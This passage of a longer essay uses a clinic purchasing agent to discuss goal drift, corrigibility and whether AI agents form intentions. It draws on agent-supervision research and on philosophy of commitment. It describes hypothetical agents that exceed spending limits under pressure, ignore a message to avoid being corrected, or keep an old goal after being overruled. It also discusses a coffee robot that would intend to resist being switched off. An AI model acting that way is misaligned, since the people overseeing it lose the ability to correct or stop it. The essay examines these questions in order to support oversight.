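Shen and colleagues trained a second agent to watch the first and intervene. At each step, it quickly estimates whether an intervention would matter. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons at length and writes guidance for the first agent. During training, the researchers stopped earlier runs at various points, tried several interventions at each, and compared the final results with those of runs without intervention. The second agent learned when intervening mattered and which guidance helped,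 while the first agent stayed unchanged.

On seven sets of search questions, the trained second agent raised the first agent's average score by 6.66 points when it intervened about once per task, and by 17.11 points when it intervened most often. Without the training, it raised the score by only 1.84 points. With the same training, a supervisor that planned the work beforehand gained about 3 points, and one that checked the answer afterwards gained about 2. The trained agent also helped three models it hadn't worked with before. In a team of five agents, intervening at every handoff raised the score by 5.34 points after training and lowered it by 7.14 points without training.

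This is good evidence that a trained supervisor can help a weak agent answer questions, but much weaker evidence that it corrects drift. The training rewarded better answers, so the supervisor learned to step in wherever that improved the answers, whatever had gone wrong. The supervisor also ran on a stronger model than the first agent. Shen and colleagues use "drift" for a subtask that crowds out the main task, such as searching again for something already found, and nobody was pressing the agent towards a rival goal. It is an open question whether the same supervisor would resist the nurses' emails or give way to them too.

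A supervisor could also monitor the model's internal activity. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports that simple classifiers used a small model's internal activity during simulated household tasks to predict failure three steps ahead, scoring 0.989 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a task may fail because of incompetence rather than drift, so after such a warning the supervisor would know to check the agent but not what was wrong.

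A bad record can spread drift, but removing the bad acts from it can backfire if their effects remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task and had two other models continue from 319 such points. The models got 66% of the remaining targets right with a truthful note about the error, compared with 51% with an empty note. Rewriting the record so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still there and the record now hid it.

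These were mistakes rather than drift towards another goal, but the lesson probably applies to drift too. If the clinic's agent has ordered from an unapproved supplier, deleting the order from the agent's history does not cancel it. It is better to add a note such as "You ordered 50 boxes on 12 May from a supplier the manager has not approved, and the order still stands."

### When an agent holds on too firmly

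An agent that never departs from its goal would also ignore the manager when she had good reason to change it. Menon and colleagues warn that agents more robust to drift may lack corrigibility. Failing to follow an authorised change can be mistaken for adherence to the original instruction. In *AgentChangeBench* (Rana and Man, 2025), where users changed what they wanted partway through, GPT-4o adapted to 92.2% of the changes to airline bookings and a Gemini model to only 48.6%.

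The goal-reversal results give some reason for optimism, because resisting pressure and accepting correction went together more than they conflicted in these tests. GPT-5.1 resisted drift best and also adopted the new goal as soon as the system prompt changed. Qwen often gave way to an inherited record, and it kept pursuing profit after the system prompt changed its goal to cutting emissions. A natural explanation is that GPT-5.1 acts on the current system prompt, while Qwen gives more weight to what the record shows it doing.

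That kind of corrigibility depends on whether the correction arrives in the system prompt or in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt over a contradictory user message in all ten runs. This is right if the user has no authority to change the goal. But if a manager writes the system prompt in March and sends a correction as a user message in May, the agent might keep to the old goal.

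The goal-reversal test also made correction easy to accept, because the agents didn't know the prompt would change and couldn't prevent it. An agent that expects its instruction to be withdrawn may have a reason to avoid hearing about it, as the purchasing agent did with the unopened message. To test for that, researchers would have to let the agent anticipate the correction and give it a way to prevent it.

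## How the human case differs

Suppose the clinic hires a human buyer on 1 March instead of deploying an agent, and the manager gives him the same four clauses. He would probably still be following them in June. People have at least four reasons to keep to their decisions: reconsidering takes effort, other people rely on them, temptation may distort a second decision, and keeping to plans lets them direct their own lives. It isn't obvious that these reasons apply to software carrying out someone else's instruction.

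### Four reasons for keeping to a plan

The effort of reconsidering a decision matters less for the agent than for a human buyer. Suppose, with invented figures, that comparing suppliers takes the buyer 20 minutes and he earns $24 an hour. Doing it every morning would cost the clinic $8 a day, or $976 over 122 days. If the agent makes the same comparison for ten cents, the total is $12.20, which is little reason to avoid it. But part of this reason for sticking with a decision remains however cheap computing becomes. In *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, Smith (1992) argues that stability is a by-product of scheduling, because any system whose reasoning takes time must put off some questions while it deals with others.

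Coordination matters at least as much in the agent's case. Bratman notes that people are readier to arrange lunch with someone who seldom changes his plans, which gives that person a reason to be steady. The manager relies on the agent even more than a friend relies on a lunch date, because she has stopped thinking about gloves. But the agent gains nothing from her trust, so while coordination gives its designers a reason to make it steady, it is less clear that it gives the agent one.

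Temptation is harder to carry over to AI agents. In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) describes a smoker who resolves on Sunday to give up, but expects to think on Monday evening that a cigarette would be best. Holton distinguishes two principles for deciding whether the smoker should make this resolution. Under the strong principle, he shouldn't form an intention if he believes that he would rationally revise it if he reconsidered it when the time came. That seems to rule out the resolution, because on Monday he would judge by Monday's preferences. Under the weak principle, he shouldn't form an intention if he believes that he ought to reconsider and revise it. He can then resolve to give up, as long as it is rational for him not to reconsider on Monday.

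In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) considers someone who does reopen the question. A diner has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine, because a second would spoil her evening's work. When offered a second glass, she values drinking it, just this once, more than refusing. Bratman thinks a present preference of this kind normally defeats an old policy, since otherwise people would be worshipping their policies. He gives two reasons for an exception. The policy organises her conduct over many evenings while the preference concerns only this one, so the policy is a better guide to where she stands. She also knows that she will regret the second glass if she drinks it and be glad if she refuses it.

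The nurses' emails may sway an agent to exceed its spending limit, much as the wine sways the diner. But the diner's preference passes, and she regrets it the next morning. The agent's tendency to overspend may last as long as the emails and its own large orders remain in the text it reads, and it may not judge the matter differently in any later run. The relevant regret is the manager's, and an agent that expects her to be sorry in June about the missing money has a reason to keep to the limit.

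The last reason comes from Bratman's later work. Bratman (2016) argues that the practical benefits of planning can't by themselves explain why plans should be consistent, coherent and stable, and that the explanation also needs self-governance. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* reports his view that people blame themselves for forgetting a meeting or double-booking because they need to abide by norms that guide their planning. For Bratman, plans and policies are among the connections that unify a life over time and make someone the same person from year to year.

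A human buyer has a reason to stick to his plan of saving for a house, because doing so is part of governing his own life. The same reason may apply to his plans at work if he cares about doing the job well. The AI purchasing agent carries out the manager's plan for her clinic, so any self-governance at stake is the manager's. If the agent did have a life of its own to govern, it would have a reason to keep to its plan when she tried to change it, and she does not want that.

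### A buyer and an agent at the same clinic

The buyer took on the clinic's goal for reasons of his own, such as his wages, and he can resign if he comes to think the work is pointless. The agent never agreed to its goal. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that machine agents should reason about which ends are worth having as well as how to reach them. They think it isn't enough for a machine to work out what people want, because people sometimes want pointless things. Such an agent might realise that nobody reads the June report, and telling the manager would be useful. But if it stopped writing the report for that reason, she could no longer rely on it to follow any clause whose purpose it failed to see.

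The goal also persists until June in a different way. The buyer's memory of 1 March may fade, but nobody can rewrite it overnight. The agent's goal is stored in a text that the manager can change in a minute, and other people may be able to change it too. Hinchman (2017) suggests that a person who forms an intention expects his later self to be "swept along" by a story about what he is doing. A language model's tendency to continue the pattern in its record looks a little like this, but the model will also continue a pattern of another model's mistakes.

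The buyer can usually tell a decision he remembers making from one that somebody reports to him. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models showed some ability to recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they had been given. That ability can't help the purchasing agent recognise its decision of 1 March, because the internal states of that morning are gone and the agent would receive both its own note and a forged one as text.

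The clinic has only one buyer, and if he leaves in May, it has to find someone else willing to do the work. It can replace the model behind the agent in an afternoon, and the new model uses the same text without having decided anything. The clinic can also run two copies at once. If both read the clause about the report, the manager may get two reports, whereas a single buyer would remember sending the first. Bratman's idea that plans connect the stages of a single life doesn't obviously apply to two copies that share a past and then do different things.

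Finally, the buyer is accountable for what he does. If he spends the wage money on gloves, he may be ashamed, lose his job or have to explain himself, and knowing this in April helps keep him within the limit. An agent can generate an apology, but the clinic can't get its money back from the agent. *Empty Commitments* (2026) treats a commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes a creditor an action within a certain time once some condition holds, unless the creditor releases the debtor. By this definition, the agent can owe the manager a report on 15 June, but its promise is empty if nothing will start the agent that day. Someone has to set a timer to start it, and a person or company has to take responsibility for the promise so that there is someone to complain to.

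### A million dollars for an intention

These differences matter most when having a plan brings a reward in advance but carrying it out does not. Gregory Kavka devised the standard case in 1983, and Mele (1992) quotes it at length in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*. A billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if a brain scanner shows that, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, and you are free to change your mind once the money is in your account.

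Forming the intention is harder than it sounds. By the afternoon, the money is in your account or it isn't, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink it. It is hard to see how you could intend to do something while convinced that you won't even try. Kavka also rules out the obvious workarounds, which are signing a contract that would ruin you if you failed to drink, hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, and arranging to forget the relevant facts.

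Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself, and a prize for having the intention is not such a reason. Mele doubts that the puzzle establishes anything so general. He imagines Ted, who has learnt that an evil genius will make him drink any toxin left near him, whatever he decides. Ted has no reason to drink this one, but he is confident that he will, so he may as well decide to drink it and collect the million. If Ted can form the intention, then the rest of us fail to form it partly because we believe, with good reason, that we won't drink. Mele acknowledges that if Ted drank for no reason, he might not be drinking intentionally.

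Ted's sister Wilma keeps every intention until she carries it out or deliberately abandons it. She sounds like the committed agents of early AI research, but she still wouldn't win the money, because she would know at midnight that in the afternoon she would have an excellent reason to abandon the intention.

A machine could go further than Wilma. Suppose the billionaire makes his offer to a household robot, for which the toxin means a day out of action, and scans its program instead of a brain. Whether the robot gets the money depends on the rule that ends its goals:

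| When the robot's goal ends | What happens in the afternoon | Does an accurate scanner pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever a fresh decision goes against it | It doesn't drink | No |
| Only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible | It drinks | Yes |
| Also when the money no longer depends on the goal | It doesn't drink | No |
| Also when its owner calls it off | Its owner calls it off | Only if she can't reach the robot |

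The second robot has the simplest kind of persistent goal, with only Cohen and Levesque's first two exits. The third also has the exit that Levesque and colleagues added. That exit made sense when the owner no longer wanted a beer, but here it loses the million. The fourth robot loses the million because of its owner. Once the money has arrived, she has no reason to let the robot break down for a day, and a billionaire who knows this won't pay.

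So an agent built to carry through can win the prize, at least if its builder gave it the second rule before the offer came. Installing the rule afterwards would be too much like hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, which the puzzle forbids. But the agent's success doesn't show how anyone could rationally intend to drink. No reason available in the afternoon can dislodge the robot's disposition to drink, whereas for Kavka an intention is a disposition that rests on reasons for the act. The builder's good reason for wanting such a robot is not a reason for the robot to drink.

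The case is more realistic for software than for people, because a supplier might have a copy of an agent, whereas nobody has the billionaire's scanner. Suppose the glove supplier will take $400 off today's order if the agent plans to buy $100 worth of obsolete face shields on 20 June. There is no contract, and the supplier won't check in June. It decides whether to give the discount by running a copy of the agent a hundred times with the date set to 20 June and seeing whether it buys the shields. An agent that reliably follows through leaves the clinic $300 better off, while one that would change its mind on the day gets no discount.

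### Should one drink it?

Some philosophers think that a person who has formed the intention to drink should then drink. In a 1994 article, "Assure and Threaten", David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if she can expect to do better by doing so than if she had never adopted it. Drinking passes this test because being rich and briefly ill is better than being poor and well. But if a woman threatens a neighbour with a ruinous lawsuit and he ignores her, suing him would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat, so by the same test she should not sue.

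Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion by treating the problem as one of coordination. As Bratman reports his argument, a person at midnight and the same person the next afternoon are like two partners who can both gain if the second can be relied on to do his part. A resolute chooser makes a plan and sticks to it, provided that both the earlier and the later self can expect to benefit from a policy of doing so. McClennen suggests that Bratman ought to agree, because Bratman defends habits of not reconsidering plans by pointing to their long-run benefits, which he says include coordination with one's later self.

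Bratman declines. He calls his account a two-tier theory because it judges habits of reconsideration by their consequences, and particular acts by whether they come from good habits. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objects to theories of this kind. Suppose a rule of keeping promises is justified because it has the best results, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would clearly do more good. Smart argues that keeping the promise anyway, out of respect for a rule meant to produce good results, looks like superstition.

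Bratman therefore says that a good habit can make it reasonable not to reconsider a plan only when it is unclear whether reconsidering would help. When a person can plainly see that she would do better to change her plan, even counting the trouble of thinking again, she has to reconsider unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement. In the afternoon it is obvious that drinking the toxin would be silly, so the habit doesn't apply.

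The toxin and wine cases also differ in whether the person would regret giving up the resolution. According to the notes for Holton's course on MIT OpenCourseWare, Bratman's condition is that you will be glad at the end if you stick to the resolution and will regret it if you don't. The diner meets both parts. The person who drinks the toxin seems to meet neither, because he would have been just as rich without the illness. Gauthier would reply that this is the wrong comparison, because a person who reasons that way would never have become rich. The two sides disagree here about whether an act should be judged by the whole plan or only by what can still happen.

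### A stricter policy for machines

At the end of his 1992 paper, Bratman conjectures that the restriction may be unnecessary for an artificial planner. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. A reflective person wants a justification for her policies and for her particular acts.
2. If she justifies a strict policy by its results, she can't comfortably follow it when the same kind of justification clearly tells against the act in front of her.
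3. A designer who is building a planner chooses only the policy, and can choose whichever has the best results overall.
4. So a policy of keeping to plans even in obviously bad cases may suit the planner, although it wouldn't suit the person.

Bratman allows that the best policy might include an exception for obvious cases. He claims only that the designer can decide this by looking at the results, without worrying about superstition.

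One objection in the same course notes to a theory of willpower is that it makes a person "more like a machine that is locked into the plan". That may not be a drawback for someone designing a machine. Smith, however, rejected Bratman's contrast between human and artificial reasoners in his 1992 reply. He argued that people can't override all their own rules of reasoning by reflecting on them either, so reflection doesn't distinguish the two. Language models also make the contrast harder to maintain, because a model can write a fluent paragraph on why its policy is a bad one on this occasion, and that paragraph becomes part of the text from which it generates its next action. A designer can no longer assume that a planner will apply a policy without producing arguments against it.

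A plan can become harmful after an agent adopts it. The agent has settled on one brand of gloves until the end of May, under a strict policy of not reopening the choice. On 12 May the health authority recalls the brand because the gloves tear, and the agent's next order is due on the 15th. Nobody has withdrawn its instruction, so under the strict policy it spends $300 on 50 boxes that the clinic will have to throw away. Even by Gauthier's test, the agent should normally stop, because carrying on leaves the clinic worse off than if the agent had never chosen the brand.

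A policy meant to work over many cases should be judged on all of them, not on one bad case. If the agent concludes ten times during the deployment that its plan is obviously harmful, it might be right only once. The other nine times it has believed a salesman's story or misread a notice, and each needless change of plan costs $50. An escape clause that lets the agent act on these conclusions then saves $300 and loses $450, so the strict policy is better by $150. If torn gloves would also expose the clinic to a $5,000 claim from a patient, the clause saves $5,300 and is clearly better. The choice between the two policies depends on how reliable the agent's judgement is and how bad the worst case would be.

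The agent can also stop and ask the manager, whereas Bratman's solitary planner has nobody to ask when deciding whether to drink. If each question costs $5 of the manager's time and she answers correctly before the order is due, asking ten times costs $50 and saves $300, which beats both policies.

The example also makes Bratman's two cases less different. An agent that is wrong nine times out of ten has a special reason to distrust its own judgement, and Bratman's restriction makes an exception for people with such a reason. A person who knew he was wrong that often should be strict too. A machine with good judgement has little reason to be strict unless somebody rewards predictability, as the billionaire and the glove supplier do.

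Designing the policy from outside does not entirely remove Smart's problem either, because the manager can still reconsider the policy. When she reads about the recall, she will see that the policy she approved is about to waste her money, and she will want to stop the order. A policy that the agent cannot abandon on second thought may be worth having, but if the manager could not override it either, she would get a few more discounts on face shields and be unable to stop the agent from buying torn gloves.

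### Does the agent intend anything?

The toxin puzzle is about what an intention is, so it would help to know whether a language-model agent has any. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that doesn't require looking for a mind. An agent does something with the intention of causing an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for it. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

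To apply this to the clinic, suppose somebody guarantees that 50 boxes will arrive whether or not the agent orders them. If the agent would then do nothing, it was ordering in order to get the boxes. If it would still fill in the form, something else explains the order, such as a trained habit of filling in forms. The test also picks out side effects. Guaranteeing that $300 would leave the account wouldn't make doing nothing just as good, so the agent doesn't intend to spend the money. (The full definition handles agents that act for several reasons at once, none of them sufficient alone.)

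Ward and colleagues also apply the definition to a robot that fetches coffee. Under this definition, the robot intends each step its plan needs, such as getting the beans and working the machine. If somebody might switch it off before it fetches the coffee, it also intends to resist that. We therefore do not need to decide whether an agent has mental states before asking whether it intends to avoid being switched off.

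But they set aside intentions for the future, which the manager relies on. An agent that reads its instruction afresh every morning could pass the test on all 122 mornings without carrying anything over from one to the next. Their formal treatment covers only a single decision, and the version that infers intentions from behaviour assumes that the agent reliably chooses what is best for it. A model that sometimes adds up its spending wrongly may not meet that assumption.

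Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the yes-or-no question with five scales: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (acting on the world without a human in between), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A chatbot that waits for a prompt and only produces text scores low on autonomy and efficacy. The purchasing agent scores higher on efficacy because it can place orders, and perhaps on autonomy, though a timer has to start it. It also does some planning. Its position on the intentionality scale is unclear. Dung thinks a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether anything less would be enough. A model can write sentences that look like such reflection, but experiments are needed to find out whether those sentences govern its actions.

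In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *Iwan Williams*, the philosopher considers whether language models have internal states that count as intentions. He describes five marks of an intention: it directs behaviour rather than describing the world, can concern the distant future, can be abstract, commits the agent, and feeds into further planning. He compares these marks with states that researchers have found in language models. One is the function vector, which researchers proposed to explain how a model picks up a task, such as giving opposites, from a few examples. Williams doubts that the question has a clear answer, because a state may have some of the marks and lack others. His interviewer suggests that models do worst on commitment, which includes both settling on one course of action and sticking to it.

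There is some evidence that models plan over very short spans. Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, altered models' internal states at the end of one line of verse and found that this changed the rhyme at the end of the next, along with the words leading up to it. The effect appeared even in models with about a billion parameters, which are small by current standards. So a model's internal state can settle something a few words ahead and shape what comes before it, but planning for 15 June would cover a much longer span. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* also questions whether researchers can identify a system's beliefs and intentions from its internal states alone, without studying its behavior.

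For the report in June, it makes more sense to look at the whole agent, including its harness. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an intention as a structure with a target and a condition for how long it stays in force, and allows it to lie dormant until something activates it. A stored instruction with an end date and a timer nearly fits that description, but so does a paper office diary. This is a reason to think that the definition leaves out part of what people usually mean by an intention, or that meeting it also requires the model's response to the stored instruction.

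*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that language models appear to make commitments but don't actually make any. Sarma holds that a genuine agent treats some limits as non-negotiable and has a mechanism that stops it when it is about to cross one. Training from human feedback combines accuracy, politeness, safety and other goals into a single score, which the model learns to maximise. Sarma therefore argues that any limit the model has can only be one consideration that others might outweigh. An agent that weighs $2,000 against an empty shelf is treating the clinic manager's limit this way.

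The argument moves too quickly from how a model is trained to how it works afterwards. A single score during training could reward a model for refusing certain acts whatever the benefits, and the resulting model might refuse them without weighing anything. Natural selection also works on something like a single score, and it produced people who won't sell their children. The purchasing agent doesn't calculate a reward for each order when it runs. Sarma could reply that such a refusal is a trained reflex and would fail in circumstances that training didn't cover. That may be true of many models, but it doesn't follow from their having been optimised, and it needs evidence about those models.

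Sarma's stronger point is that optimising and committing are different, so success at the first does not prove the second. An agent can keep the shelf full for three months because ordering gloves makes sense each morning, yet disregard the clause about suppliers when it finds a cheaper supplier. What the agent writes does not prove commitment either. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings even if the chatbot has no intention to communicate. "I will send the report on 15 June" is then a meaningful English sentence that may turn out to be false, whether or not the agent has anything like a resolve to send it.

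### What control depends on

Much of what the manager needs to do is the same whichever account is right. A spending check in the ordering tool, a protected copy of the instruction, a timer for the report, and a way to stop the runs all work whether or not the agent has intentions. She could also test by experiment Ward and colleagues' question of whether the agent would still act if the outcome were guaranteed.

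Other conclusions do depend on whether the agent can commit itself as a person does. If it can, its record of keeping to one limit is some evidence that it will keep to the next. If it only responds to each morning's text, that record supports a forecast only for similar mornings, and she should test unusual ones separately. Blame also depends on this question. Sarma leaves accountability with people, and warns that professionals who have to check a machine's output under pressure may end up ticking boxes.

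The answer also affects where the manager has to look for the goal. Today she can withdraw the clause about the report by deleting it from the system prompt and the agent's notes, because no other record of it survives from one run to the next. Some safety researchers worry about systems with hidden intentions that conflict with people's interests, and reading the prompt and notes wouldn't be enough to find those. If an agent's parameters changed as it worked, deleting the clause might leave the goal in place. The manager would then have to wait and see whether the agent stopped pursuing it, as an employer does after telling a long-serving buyer to stop.
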